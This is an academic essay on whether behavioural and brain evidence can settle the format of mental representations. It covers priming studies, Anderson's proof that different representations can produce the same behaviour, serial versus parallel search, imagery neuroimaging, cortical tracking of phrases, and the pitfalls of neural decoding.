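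Meaning could explain this effect, since both sentences describe something passing from one person to another. Bock and Helga Loebell (1990) therefore used primes like "The 747 was landing by the control tower". This sentence is active and describes a place, but it divides into phrases in the same way as the passive "The 747 was alerted by the control tower". It increased people's use of passives about as much as real passives did. "Susan brought a book to Stella" also primed "The girl gave a book to the boy", but "Susan brought a book to study", which has nearly the same rhythm but a different structure, did not.

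Holly Branigan and Martin Pickering (2017), in *An Experimental Approach to Linguistic Representation*, argue from such results that linguists should rely on priming more than on judgements:

1. If processing one sentence affects how people process another, the two share some representation.
2. If they share no relevant words, meaning or rhythm, what they share must be syntactic structure.
3. "The 747 was landing by the control tower" primes passives.
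4. So the two have the same syntactic structure.
5. Nobody thinks that the sentence about landing moves its object to the front, so the passive doesn't either.

They point out that a judgement is about whether a sentence belongs to the language, and only indirectly about which sentences have the same structure. People also make judgements deliberately, and many things can influence those judgements, whereas people are mostly unaware of being primed. Priming therefore has an advantage in a dispute like Quine's, because grammars that allow exactly the same sentences can still differ in which ones they give the same structure. The two-rule grammar for the elephant sentence, unlike the one-rule grammar, uses the same rule in "an elephant in my pajamas" and "elephants in my pajamas". An experimenter could test whether one phrase primes the other, provided their shared meaning didn't confound the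 result.

In one of the replies published with Branigan and Pickering's article, Phoebe Gaston, Nick Huang and Colin Phillips objected that there is no developed theory of priming. Without one, we don't know which shared properties cause it, or how much two structures must have in common before an effect appears. Two sentences could share part of a tree and still fail to prime each other. The three researchers thought judgements often allow clearer inferences, since linguists at least have detailed arguments about what makes a sentence unacceptable. The first premise of Branigan and Pickering's argument is itself a linking hypothesis, and it gives little guidance when priming is absent.

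Jayden Ziegler, Jesse Snedeker and Eva Wittenberg welcomed the method but thought the results were too varied to support Branigan and Pickering's conclusions, because meaning and the order of roles can also cause priming. Ziegler, Snedeker and others later tested the crucial case, Bock and Loebell's sentences about places, which had all contained "by", as passives do. Their experiment, published in 2019, confirmed that these sentences prime passives as strongly as passives themselves do. But sentences with another preposition, such as "The 747 has landed near the control tower", did not prime passives.

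This removes the best support for the second premise in the case of the passive, because the two sentences did share a relevant word. Priming between "to" and "for" is better evidence for abstract structure. Bock found in 1989 that a sentence about baking a cake for someone makes people more likely to say that a man is reading a book to a boy. The prepositions differ, but in both sentences someone does something for another person's benefit, so critics can still attribute the priming to shared meaning.

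## Anderson's proof that different representations can produce the same behaviour

Sachs's listeners quickly forgot the wording of a sentence but remembered who had sent the letter to whom. Several psychologists took results like hers as evidence that people store the abstract meaning of a sentence. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, lists three other possible explanations. People might store a mental picture of the event. They might convert every sentence to a standard form, such as the active voice, and know not to rely on that form when asked about the original wording. Or they might keep the exact words but ignore the difference between active and passive because it hardly ever matters.

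Anderson thought psychologists could generally find alternatives like these, and he offered a proof. It weakened his own position as much as anyone else's, because he and Gordon Bower had argued five years earlier that people store what they see and what they read as the same kind of abstract statement.

### Pictures or propositions

The proof came out of a dispute about mental imagery. People who try to remember a room often report seeing it in the mind's eye. Both sides accepted that people have this experience, but they disagreed about what kind of internal representation lies behind it. Allan Paivio, Stephen Kosslyn, Roger Shepard and others thought it was something spatial, quite unlike the representation of words. Anderson takes this to mean a picture, made up of dots that each have a colour and a brightness. Imagery theorists usually disowned the picture metaphor, but he couldn't find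 any other definite version of their theory. Pylyshyn and others thought that the mind stores propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false, such as that the lamp is beside the sofa.

Neither side had a decisive argument. Pylyshyn argued in 1973 that people can describe pictures in words and draw what they read about, so they must translate pictures and words into a common format. Anderson replied that if translating between two formats always required a third, translating pictures into the common format would require yet another, and so on for ever.

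Kosslyn and James Pomerantz defended images by comparing a map with a chart of the distances between cities. The map is better for seeing whether three cities lie on a straight line, and the chart is better for working out the length of a flight from New York to Los Angeles to Miami. But someone with the chart can check whether two of the distances add up to the third, and someone with the map can measure the flight with a piece of string marked in miles. How useful a format is depends on the processes that use it, and Anderson concludes that nobody can test a representation separately from those processes.

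### The proof

Anderson divides any theory of a mental task into three kinds of process. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus into an internal representation. Transformation, T, turns one representation into another, and may happen many times. Decoding, D, turns a representation into a response. Someone who studies only behaviour can observe the stimulus, the response and the time between them.

Suppose a theory M uses pictures, and we want a theory M* that uses propositions but behaves in exactly the same way. We need a translation, f, that turns every picture into a list of propositions. It has to be one-to-one, so that no two pictures share a list. A list containing only the proposition that the lamp is beside the sofa would fail, because it would fit both a picture with the lamp on the left and one with the lamp on the right. The translation must also have a computable inverse, f⁻¹, which is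 a definite procedure for getting from the list back to the picture. Otherwise M* might have to do something that no machine could do.

We can now define the processes of M*. The symbol ∘ means "after", so each formula runs from right to left.

- E* = f∘E. Encode the stimulus as M does, then translate the picture into propositions.
- T* = f∘T∘f⁻¹. Translate the propositions into a picture, transform it as M does, then translate the result into propositions.
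- D* = D∘f⁻¹. Translate the propositions into a picture, then respond as M does.

Give both theories the same stimulus, S:

1. M encodes S as a picture, I₁ = E(S). M* encodes S as f(I₁), the translation of that picture.
2. M transforms I₁ into I₂ = T(I₁). M* computes f(T(f⁻¹(f(I₁)))). Since f⁻¹ undoes f, this equals f(T(I₁)), which is f(I₂).
3. The same reasoning applies to every further transformation, so M* always holds the translation of whatever M holds.
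4. M responds with D(I₂). M* responds with D(f⁻¹(f(I₂))), which is also D(I₂).

Anderson's proof can be illustrated with two clerks, one who keeps records in ordinary numerals and one who keeps them in Roman numerals. To double 6, the first clerk writes 12. The second reads VI, converts it to 6, doubles it and records XII. If both send out bills in ordinary numerals, customers can't tell which clerk is which.

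The proof doesn't require the representations to be pictures or propositions. Anderson also argues that a suitable f will nearly always exist. One way to build f is to work back from the picture to a stimulus that would have produced it, and then encode that stimulus as propositions. This is possible if both kinds of encoding are primitive recursive, which roughly means we can set a limit in advance on how much computation they take. Anderson finds it hard to imagine that the brain does anything more powerful.

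### A tilted R

In experiments by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. The further people have to turn an object in tasks like this, the longer they take, as though they were rotating it in their heads. Anderson works out two models of the task.

The picture model encodes the letter as a grid of 1s and 0s, with a 1 for each dark square. It rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. (Anderson has to assume that some feature indicates when the letter is upright, even though the model has not yet recognised it.) The model then compares the grid with a stored grid of an upright R. If enough squares match, it answers "normal", and otherwise "reversed".

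The propositional model has a list of statements about the letter's six strokes. They specify which strokes are straight, how long each one is, where it begins and ends, and at what angle it meets its neighbours. The list also gives the direction of each key point from the middle of the upright stroke, in degrees anticlockwise from "directly to the right". Anderson supplies the directions for the upright R, and the others follow from them:

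| Point | Upright R | R tilted 30° clockwise | Upright mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the upright stroke | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Where the top bar meets the curve | 63 | 33 | 117 |
| Where the curve meets the leg | 0 | 330 | 180 |
| Bottom of the upright stroke | 270 | 240 | 270 |
| Bottom of the leg | 315 | 285 | 225 |

To turn the letter by ten degrees, the model adds 10 to every direction and changes nothing else in the list. After three steps, the tilted R has the same directions as the stored one. A tilted mirror image ends up with the directions in the last column, which don't match those of the stored R. Both models therefore give the right answers, and both need more steps when the letter has further to turn.

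In this example, the propositional model never has to translate its list back into a picture. The formula f∘T∘f⁻¹ gives one way to compute T*, but there may be a much simpler one, just as a clerk who is good with Roman numerals can double VI without converting it to 6.

### Matching the response times

The proof that the responses match needs no assumption about speed, but matching the response times does. Suppose M takes 20 milliseconds to turn a picture by one step, and each translation takes 5. If M* literally translates, turns the picture and translates again, it takes 30 milliseconds. Anderson therefore assumes that M* can carry out T faster than M can, here in 10 milliseconds, so that every full step takes the same time in both. He thinks that psychologists don't know enough about the brain to rule out this assumption, and that simpler versions of T* will usually make it unnecessary.

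This is quite a strong assumption. A crowded picture would presumably take longer to translate than a simple one, so the time saved elsewhere would have to match the translation time exactly for each picture. We could instead make M* very fast and have it wait before the next step, but then it would need a way to work out how long M would have taken.

### What Anderson concluded

Anderson concludes that psychologists will never be able to settle what an internal representation is like, for example whether it is pictorial or propositional, unless physiology supplies decisive evidence. Such evidence would be something like a grid of activity on the surface of the brain that corresponds to a picture of the object. He considers such a discovery possible in principle but unlikely.

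Theories of imagery can still be tested. A particular representation combined with particular processes makes predictions, and if those predictions are wrong, so is every other combination that makes the same ones. Anderson thought no existing model of either kind came close to accounting rigorously for the data, and he recommended building one that did, without worrying whether others might do equally well.

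He also thought that parsimony and efficiency might show how many formats the mind uses, though not what they are like. If memory for faces and memory for verbal descriptions obey the same laws, it is simpler to assume one format for both. Anderson and Paulson found some evidence for this. Learning one kind of material interfered with the other, and the same principles of interference seemed to apply to both.

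In Cooper and Podgorny's experiments, people had to recognise irregular polygons with between 6 and 24 points, and the number of points made no difference to how long they took. If complexity slows people down with words but not with shapes, a theory that uses a single format for both has to say that the mind processes words more slowly than it could, which Anderson calls "outrageously inefficient". But he had doubts about the experiment, because the wrong answers for the more complex polygons had more of their points moved, so people could reject them while remembering a smaller share of the shape.

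Anderson favoured three formats on grounds of efficiency. The programming language INTERLISP had lists for symbols, arrays for spatial information and strings for text, because programmers had found it too slow to do everything with lists. He found it plausible that evolution had done something similar. But a single format is more parsimonious, so the two criteria he hoped would settle the matter conflicted.

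### When a translation leaves something out

In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), Hayes-Roth argues that Anderson's theorem doesn't support his conclusions. He rejects the assumption that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories. He also rejects the assumption that propositional models deserve as much credibility as image models because they can account for the same data. He thinks that different representations can produce qualitatively different performance. Anderson answered both Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

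The assumption of an invertible function restricts the theorem. As Anderson points out, a chart of distances doesn't show which city is further north. A map and its mirror image have the same chart. Similarly, if the list for the letter R included only the lengths of the strokes and the angles between them, it would be identical to the list for R's mirror image, and a model that used these lists could only guess between the two. So the theorem guarantees a mimic only for propositional theories that preserve all the distinctions in the pictures.

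We can always meet this condition by writing one proposition for each dot ("the square in row 3, column 5 is dark"). But hardly anyone wanted to defend such a theory, because much of the appeal of propositions was that they leave out irrelevant detail. Anderson's list of six strokes is closer to what the propositional theorists had in mind, but it isn't a complete translation, because two grids that differ by a stray dot would get the same list. He avoids this problem by assuming clean displays and only a few kinds of line.

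The tidy model wouldn't make quite the same mistakes as the picture model either. Turning a grid by ten degrees puts most of the dark squares between two positions, so the picture model has to round them off, and the letter gets more ragged at every step. The tidy model just adds 10 to a direction, which doesn't distort the letter. The picture model should therefore make more errors when it has to turn a letter further, while the tidy model should not. A propositional model could copy these errors if its list recorded all the ragged edges, but then it would no longer be tidy. Hayes-Roth seems to be right that the choice of format can affect performance, at least if we use each format in its natural way, though Anderson can still say that the mind may not use it that way.

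Credibility is harder to judge. Critics complained that imagery theorists had predicted results while propositional theorists adjusted their models afterwards. Anderson doubts that imagery theorists made many real predictions. Kosslyn, for example, found in 1975 that people take longer to check a detail of an object when they imagine the object small, and he explained this by saying that mental images have a limited grain. But one might just as well have expected a smaller image to have a finer grain. A propositional theorist can say that people call up fewer facts about an object when they imagine it small, and this explanation is no more arbitrary than Kosslyn's.

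This is a fair answer about image size, but not a general defence. If a theorist would have adjusted the model to fit any result, its fit is hardly evidence for it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable adjustment exists, but the theorist may have had no reason to expect it.

### Times that need an explanation

Pylyshyn criticised Anderson's argument in 1979 and returned to it in his 1988 talk, where he compares people who make such claims to cranks who think we can't tell whether the earth is flat. He imagines two theories that predict the same responses at the same times. In one, the theorist simply calculates the times from an equation, while in the other, the times correspond to the number of operations the system performs. He thinks nearly all psychologists would prefer the second theory.

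They probably would, and with good reason, since a theory that derives the times from the operations explains why a larger tilt takes longer, while an equation only describes the fact. Pylyshyn's criterion therefore counts against a mimic that finishes early and then waits for the right moment to respond. But it doesn't count against Anderson's main construction, because M* takes one step for every step of M. In the letter task, both models take nine steps of ten degrees for a tilt of 90 degrees.

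Neither model explains why the steps are small. Kosslyn and Pomerantz had raised this as an objection to propositions. A propositional system could turn an object by 180 degrees just by swapping left with right and top with bottom, so 180 degrees should be easier than 45, but people take longer over 180. Anderson replies that it is equally arbitrary to make the picture model turn its grid gradually, since a computer can calculate a large rotation as quickly as a small one. He could have added that turning a grid by 180 degrees is easier than turning it by 45, because it only means reversing the order of the rows and of the dots in each row. If the model's designer chose the small steps to fit the data, the times don't follow from either format.

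The test Pylyshyn applied to Sherlock Holmes could help with this. If a regularity changes rationally with what people believe, he attributes it to their beliefs and not to their fixed mental machinery. People might mentally turn letters gradually because they know real objects turn gradually and think they should imagine a real object. An experimenter could give them a different idea of how the object moves and see whether their response times change accordingly. If the times did change, they would be evidence of what people know about moving objects, but little evidence of whether people store pictures. If the times stayed the same, that would suggest fixed machinery, but it still wouldn't reveal the format.

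### Serial and parallel search

Anderson also thought psychologists couldn't determine whether mental processes happen one at a time (serially) or all at once (in parallel), and he cited earlier work by James Townsend. But Townsend came to believe that good experiments could often answer the question.

The best-known case is Sternberg's 1966 experiment, in which people searched a memorised list of up to six digits for a test digit. Each additional digit added about 40 milliseconds to the response time. People seemed to compare the test digit with one item at a time, taking about 40 milliseconds for each. Many psychologists assumed that a parallel search would take the same time however many digits there were.

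Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains why this is a mistake. Even if each comparison takes the same time on average, some will be slower than others, and a parallel search that has to finish them all takes as long as the slowest one. That time is likely to increase with the number of digits. This kind of parallel search produces a curve that gradually flattens, and Sternberg could rule it out because his results formed a straight line. But the comparisons might also compete for limited mental capacity. Suppose that a comparison takes 40 milliseconds with all the capacity available. A serial search of three digits takes 120 milliseconds. A parallel search gives each digit a third of the capacity, so each comparison takes three times as long and the search still takes 120 milliseconds. Actual models allow the times to vary at random, but Townsend and others showed in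 the 1970s that wide classes of them can mimic each other in this way.

The models were hard to separate because psychologists kept varying the number of items, which affects serial searches and limited parallel ones alike. Townsend describes several experiments that avoid this problem:

- Make every item a target. Someone who searches serially can stop after the first item, so extra targets make no difference. In most parallel searches they speed up the response, because any of them may finish first. Experiments of this kind have mostly favoured parallel search.
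- Show five items together for 200 milliseconds, then show them one after another for 200 milliseconds each. In a serial search each item gets only about 40 milliseconds of processing when they appear together, so people should make more mistakes. Eriksen and Spencer (1969) and Shiffrin and Gardner (1972) used this method, and their results supported parallel processing.
- Keep the number of items the same and slow down the processing of each one separately, for example by making it dimmer. Suppose that two items take 100 milliseconds each, or 150 when dim. A serial search of both takes 200 milliseconds, 250 with one dim item and 300 with two. An unlimited parallel search takes 100, then 150, and still 150 with two dim items, because the delays overlap.

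All of these methods depend on assumptions. The last one works only if dimming one item does not affect how the other is processed, and even comparing presentation times may fail to separate a few models. The answers can also vary with the task, since people seem able to process simple patterns in parallel but may have to process complex ones one at a time. Later experiments that slowed the comparisons separately in a memory search like Sternberg's found that some people searched serially and others in parallel. *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* (Townsend, Yang and Burns, 2011) still describes the two kinds of model as "shockingly hard to tell apart", partly because researchers have often confused the question with others, such as when the search stops.

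This history doesn't refute Anderson's theorem. The serial and parallel models matched on one measurement, average time against number of items, and differed when experimenters measured something else. Anderson's M* matches M on every measurement of behaviour, provided that the assumption about speed holds. But the theorem gave him no reason to treat the serial question like the picture question. M* can represent information in a different format from M, but each operation of M has a counterpart in M* in the same order, so if M performs its operations one after another, M* does too.

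Townsend's experience is also a reason not to give up early on telling theories apart. In 1978 it was reasonable to think that the two kinds of search were indistinguishable, since the usual experiments couldn't separate them. When someone reports that two theories fit the data equally well, it is worth asking whether they fit all possible data equally well or only the kind collected so far.

### Whether the difference matters

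Anderson knew that some readers would find the distinction between M and M* almost meaningless because their operations correspond so exactly, and he agreed. Because f pairs their representations step by step, the two are strongly equivalent at this level of description, even by Buller's strict definition.

Whether anything important is left depends on how M* carries out its steps. If it follows the formula literally, it builds a picture during every transformation. An imagery theorist could then fairly say that M* has mental pictures and stores them as propositions between transformations. The theorem guarantees only this kind of mimic. Someone has to devise one that works entirely with propositions, like the model that adds 10 to a direction.

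If such a model exists, the operations that are simple in it differ from those that are simple in the picture model. Simon, in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, describes three ways to find out whether two lines in a geometrical figure cross. One can prove it as a theorem, write down the coordinates of the points and solve a pair of equations, or draw the figure and look. All three give the same answer, but people who each had only one of the methods would find different problems easy and would probably make different mistakes.

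The difference in format also matters when a representation is damaged. Damage to one corner of a grid might remove the bottom of the R's leg and whatever else was there, whereas damage to a list might remove the statement of how long the leg is. Anderson could treat the damage to the grid as one more transformation and translate it with f, but the corresponding damage to the list would have to alter several statements at once in exactly the right way. That is possible, but nobody would expect a physical list to be damaged like that. Evans used the same reasoning when he asked which sentences a speaker would lose together.

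Such evidence can be hard to interpret, though. Pylyshyn argued in 1973 that mental images are not stored as pictures, because people who forget part of an image usually forget a meaningful part, such as a whole object, rather than an arbitrary patch. Anderson answers with a model in which someone remembers a chessboard as several small, overlapping pictures, each showing a meaningful group of pieces, with verbal labels such as "knight attacks king". Someone who forgets one of these pictures would also lose a meaningful part of the board.

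The theorem also applies to grammatical trees. Mathematicians can assign a different whole number to every possible tree and recover the tree from its number. A listener could in principle store a number for "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", with no separate state inside it for "an elephant in my pajamas". Behaviour alone couldn't rule this out, so it can't establish explicit representation in Pylyshyn's sense, which requires the state for the whole sentence to contain states for its parts. But the listener would still need different numbers for the sentence's two readings. To turn the sentence into "It was an elephant in my pajamas that I shot", the listener would also have to work out from the number which words move together, unless they had memorised the answer for every sentence.

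## What evidence from the brain adds

Anderson's proof left one way out. Physiology might reveal the format of a representation even if behaviour could not. Buller goes further and argues that psychologists can't properly interpret response times, their most useful behavioural evidence, until they know something about the brain. His argument concerns cases like the arithmetical machine:

1. For any procedure that gives the right outputs, indefinitely many others give the same outputs through different steps.
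2. Errors can't separate these procedures, because people's errors are among the outputs that all of them reproduce.
3. People's descriptions of their own thinking can't separate them either, because even accurate descriptions leave out the elementary steps.
4. That leaves response times. But a model specifies a number of steps, while an experiment measures milliseconds. Researchers can compare the two only if they have reason to think that each type of step takes a fairly constant time.
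5. They have such a reason only if each type of step corresponds to a type of brain state.
6. Unless the slower problem involves all the steps of the faster one and some more, they also need to know which brain states go with which steps, and how long those states last.
7. So choosing between the procedures requires research on the brain.

A numerical example illustrates the fourth premise. Suppose people take 600 milliseconds to solve problem A and 480 to solve problem B. Two models both solve B in 12 steps, but one solves A in 15 steps and the other in 10. The 15-step model fits these times if every step takes 40 milliseconds. The 10-step model has fewer steps for the slower problem, but it fits just as well if each step takes 60 milliseconds for A and 40 for B. Step times could vary in this way even if every step were the firing of one neuron, since Buller cites firing times from 0.2 to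 0.5 milliseconds, depending on the type of neuron.

One could reply that it would be a strange coincidence if everyone's brain used slow steps for A and fast ones for B on every occasion. Buller agrees, but he thinks we have reason to expect regular timing only if the same step always involves the same type of brain state. If a step could take a different physical form each time, there would be no reason for its duration to stay the same.

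### Whether steps have to match types of brain state

The fifth premise seems too strong. A computer may load the same program into a different part of its memory each time, so different circuits hold the number 12 on different runs. The steps still take the same time on each run because they all follow one clock. Evidence from response times depends on steps of predictable length, which a system can have without a fixed physical state for each step.

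Buller could say that the circuits are all of one type. He says something similar about patients who lose an ability through brain damage and later recover it, presumably because another part of the brain has taken over. He suggests that either the new mental process isn't the same as the old one or the two brain processes belong to the same type. That may be right, but the more loosely we define a type of brain state, the less we need to know about the brain to accept the premise.

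Behaviour can also provide evidence about how long a step takes. In Miller and McKean's experiment, for instance, the time people took to make two changes to a sentence was roughly the sum of the times for each change alone. Someone who thinks that steps run at different speeds in different problems may have to assume a new speed for every problem, and the theory becomes less credible with each new assumption, even without evidence from the brain.

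I think Buller can still draw a weaker but useful conclusion, that research on the brain can check the speeds a theorist would otherwise be free to choose. The psychologist Myra Smith pointed out to him that real competing theories never make exactly the same behavioural predictions. He accepted this, since his concern was the logic of choosing between theories. In practice, then, behaviour may well be enough to decide between the theories people propose.

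Step lengths could not rule out Anderson's M*, which matches the response times as well as the responses. Researchers would have to examine the representation itself to rule out a rival like that.

### Images in the visual cortex

Anderson wrote in 1978 that no neuroscientist had found anything like direct evidence of mental images or propositions, and that physiological data usually required riskier chains of inference than behaviour did. Imagery theorists had pointed out that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones. Anderson replied that the right half might store propositions about what people see and the left half propositions about what they read.

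The two halves of the brain might also use the same information in different ways. In an experiment by Patterson and Bradshaw, people memorised faces and then compared them with test faces. The right half did better when the faces were easy to tell apart, and the left half did better when they were hard to tell apart. People had learned the faces in the same way for both tasks, so the difference seemed to come from how each half processed the faces rather than from what the brain had stored.

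Farah (1987), in *Is visual imagery really visual?*, took up the more tractable question of whether imagining something uses some of the same representations as seeing it. Behavioural experiments had not settled this, because whenever imagery resembled vision, Pylyshyn could say that people know, perhaps unconsciously, how seeing works and imitate it. Farah pointed out that people cannot learn which parts of their brains are active when they see, and cannot increase blood flow to those parts at will.

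In one of the studies she reviewed, Roland and Friberg (1985) measured blood flow in the brains of 11 people during three tasks: counting down from 50 in threes, running through a well-known jingle skipping every other word, and imagining a walk from their front door, turning left and right alternately. Blood flow to the visual areas at the back of the brain increased only during the imagined walk. Georg Goldenberg and colleagues compared questions about appearance, such as whether pine trees are a darker green than grass, with questions that need no image, such as whether the categorical imperative is an ancient grammatical form. Blood flow to the visual areas was higher during the questions about appearance, even though people found them easier, so extra effort can't explain the difference.

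Activity in these areas might still be a by-product of imagery and contribute nothing to it. Farah therefore looked at what happens when the areas are damaged. Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti studied two patients with damage on the right side of the brain who tended to ignore things on their left. They asked the patients to imagine standing at one end of the cathedral square in Milan, a place both knew well, and describe the view. The patients omitted the buildings on their left. When they imagined the view from the opposite end, they described the buildings they had just omitted and left out the ones they had described before.

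The patients evidently remembered the whole square but had difficulty with the left side of whatever view they were imagining. Neither knew that anything was wrong with their vision, so they were unlikely to be acting out a defect. Farah also counted 28 published cases of people who could see objects but not identify them. Fourteen had a matching problem with imagery. Only three reportedly had normal imagery, and their doctors had relied on the patients' own opinions.

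This is good evidence that imagery uses parts of the visual system, but Farah, following the philosopher Ned Block, warned that it doesn't settle what format images take. The brain might use descriptions for both seeing and imagining. Even the patients in Milan could have had a list of statements about the square and been unable to retrieve the ones marked "on my left".

Stephen Kosslyn thought that brain scans could settle the format too. Several visual areas resemble maps, because neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring points on the brain's surface. In area 17, one of the earliest of these, the centre of the visual field is represented at the back and the outer parts further forward. *In search of occipital activation during visual mental imagery*, by Kosslyn and Ochsner, describes an experiment in which 16 people closed their eyes, imagined a capital letter at a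 small or large size, and decided whether it had some feature, such as a curved line. Small letters produced more activity towards the back of the region and large ones more activity further forward, as expected if the brain laid the letter out on the map. Three people didn't show the usual delay in judging small images, and the result was clearer without them.

Other laboratories had failed to find such activity. Kosslyn and Ochsner suggest that this was partly because researchers had compared imagery with rest, and people may daydream in pictures while resting. In one study, researchers told participants to rest by imagining blackness. But Kosslyn and Ochsner accept that some people show no activity in area 17 during imagery, and suggest that only detailed imagery may require that area.

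Pylyshyn replied in the early 2000s that activity in visual areas does not show that mental images have a picture format. If imagery uses the visual system, it uses whatever format vision uses, which is also in dispute. He also pointed out that people can rotate and scan imagined objects in depth, although the map on the brain's surface is flat.

The experiment with letter sizes is stronger evidence than activity alone, because the size of the imagined letter changed where the activity occurred. But people who imagine a small letter may also attend to the centre of the visual field, which could have the same effect even if they store the letter as a list of strokes. In 2019 Mario Senden and colleagues went further and reconstructed the rough shapes of imagined letters from activity in early visual areas. That is quite close to the grid on the brain's surface that Anderson thought would be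 decisive and did not expect anyone to find.

This finding would be less impressive if nothing in the brain used the grid. In a commentary printed after Kosslyn and Ochsner's, Morris Moscovitch, Marlene Behrmann and Gordon Winocur objected that scans can show which areas are active during imagery but not which ones it needs. The best answer comes from a patient whom Farah and two colleagues tested before and after surgeons removed the occipital lobe, which contains area 17, from one side of the brain. After the operation, the largest image the patient could form was only about half as wide in the mind's eye as before, apparently because half the map was gone. This is only one patient, but together with the reconstructed letters, the result makes a fairly strong case that some imagery depends on a map-like format.

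### Brain rhythms and the parts of a sentence

Nobody expects to find a tree for "I shot an elephant in my pajamas" laid out on the surface of the brain, so researchers have looked for signs of its timing instead. Nai Ding and colleagues (2016) played people a steady stream of one-syllable words, such as "dry fur rubs skin fat rat sensed fear", with no pauses or changes of pitch to mark the phrases. In the Chinese version each syllable lasted 250 milliseconds, so people heard four syllables, two phrases and one sentence every second. The researchers recorded the brain's magnetic field and measured how strongly it fluctuated at each rate:

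| What Chinese listeners heard | Rates with a clear peak (per second) |
|---|---|
| Sentences with a two-syllable noun and a two-syllable verb or verb phrase | 4, 2 and 1 |
| The two-syllable verbs and verb phrases alone | 4 and 2 |
| Sentences with a one-syllable verb and a three-syllable noun or noun phrase | 4 and 1 |
| Shuffled syllables | 4 |

When English speakers listened to the Chinese sentences, their brain activity followed only the rhythm of the syllables. Nothing in the sound repeated at the slower rates, so Ding and colleagues concluded that the brain was building phrases and sentences.

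Frank and Yang (2018), in *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension*, got almost the same peaks without combining words into phrases or sentences. They used a program that uses a large amount of text to give each word a list of about 300 numbers, so that words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The lists for "fur" and "skin" are similar, and the list for "rubs" is quite different. They put the lists in the order of the words people had heard and measured the rhythms in the numbers, using 12 versions of the lists to stand for 12 listeners.

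The peaks appeared because the sentences were so regular. In "dry fur rubs skin" every second word is a noun and every fourth word is a verb, so similar numbers recur twice per sentence for nouns and once for verbs. The model does not represent phrases, and it gives a word the same list of numbers whatever its neighbours are. Unlike people, the model still showed a faint rhythm of one per second for the shuffled syllables, probably because each syllable had kept its old position in the sentence.

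Frank and Yang point out that a model that builds hierarchical structure also predicts similar peaks, and they don't claim to have shown that the brain ignores phrases. They propose a test that replaces all the nouns in the English sentences with random words of other kinds. The words would no longer form sentences, but an adjective and a verb would still appear once in the span of each original sentence. The sentence rhythm should disappear if it comes from sentence structure and remain if it comes from the kinds of word.

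Later experiments have separated the two explanations in similar ways. Burroughs and colleagues played people two-word phrases of many kinds, such as "too good", "want fame" and "from rice", so that no kind of word recurred at regular intervals. Brain activity still tracked the phrases, but less closely than when every phrase was an adjective and a noun.

Zhao, Martin and Coopmans (2024), in *Structural and sequential regularities modulate phrase-rate neural tracking*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 20 Mandarin speakers who heard two words a second. Some sequences had phrases but no regular order, because the verb and its adverb changed places at random ("again do", "state clearly"). Others had a regular order but no phrases, because every second word was a noun and the rest were random ("electricity fake", "hair again"). Brain activity at the rate of one word pair per second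 was stronger for grammatical sequences than for sequences without syntactic structure, but it also tracked the regular recurrence of nouns.

Ding and colleagues' peaks therefore seem to have had at least two sources. The rhythm also differed between phrases like "feed fish", where the noun completes the meaning of the verb, and phrases like "send outwards", where the adverb only modifies it. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the brain is sensitive to the type of structure, although nouns and adverbs also differ in meaning.

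The brain responses could also have other sources. Zhao and colleagues report that Dutch speakers who knew no Chinese gradually began to track two-syllable Chinese words, guided only by the probability that one syllable would follow another. *Overt and implicit prosody contribute to neurophysiological responses* (2022) adds the rhythm and melody of speech, including any that listeners supply themselves. The same problem arose with the clicks that people displaced towards phrase boundaries. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Language Comprehension and Cortical Tracking* (2024), native English speakers tracked syllables, phrases and sentences, while people who had learned English as a second language did not track the sentences. This result fits nearly all these explanations, because a less fluent listener knows less about the words, the grammar and the melody.

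Even if further work showed that the rhythms come from phrases, we still might not be able to tell from them which phrases. Take Quine's sentence ABC, which one grammar divides into AB and C and another into A and BC. Suppose people hear it over and over, and the brain responds whenever a part begins. It responds to A and C on the first division and to A and B on the second. Both patterns are two responses followed by a gap, repeated, so they have exactly the same peaks.

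Knowing which words the brain responds to isn't enough to show how they are grouped. If researchers found responses to A and C in the sequence ABC, the parts might be AB and C, with a response at the beginning of each, or A and BC, with a response at the end of each. To choose, they need a linking hypothesis about when the brain responds. *A mechanism for the cortical computation of hierarchical linguistic structure* argues more generally that an adequate hypothesis would have to explain how the brain gets from speech to a hierarchy of parts and why doing so produces the observed activity.

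### Information that the brain may not use

Neuroscientists often try to find out what a pattern of brain activity represents by decoding it. They train a program, called a classifier, to tell from the activity which of several things a person is looking at, much as machine-learning researchers train a probe on a network's activations. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, reconstruct the reasoning that leads from successful decoding to representation:

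1. If a classifier can tell from brain activity what someone is seeing, the activity contains information about it.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, it must be possible to decode it, because other parts of the brain have to.
3. To represent something is to carry information about it in a form that the brain can use.
4. A linear classifier, which just adds up the activity at different points with different weights, works roughly as a neuron does when it receives signals from many others.
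5. So if a linear classifier can decode something, that is strong evidence that the brain represents it.

They accept that linear classifiers are biologically plausible but reject the conclusion, because a linear classifier can exploit almost any difference between two patterns, whether or not any neuron responds to it. Their best example is motion perception. Area V5 specialises in motion, and most of its cells respond to a particular direction, whereas fewer than half the cells in V1 (another name for area 17) are sensitive to motion. Yet Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from brain scans more accurately with V1 (86 per cent) than with V5 (65 per cent), so someone relying on these scores would wrongly conclude that V1 is the area specialised for motion.

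Failure to decode information from a brain scan is no more reliable a guide to what the brain represents than success is. Recordings from single neurons in macaques show that certain brain areas strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but researchers could not decode this from scans of the same areas.

A successful classifier can also mislead researchers about the format of a representation. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that stored numbers in binary, which the researchers decoded using features of the numbers' decimal form. The decoding worked because binary and decimal map onto each other systematically, much like pictures and propositions in Anderson's proof.

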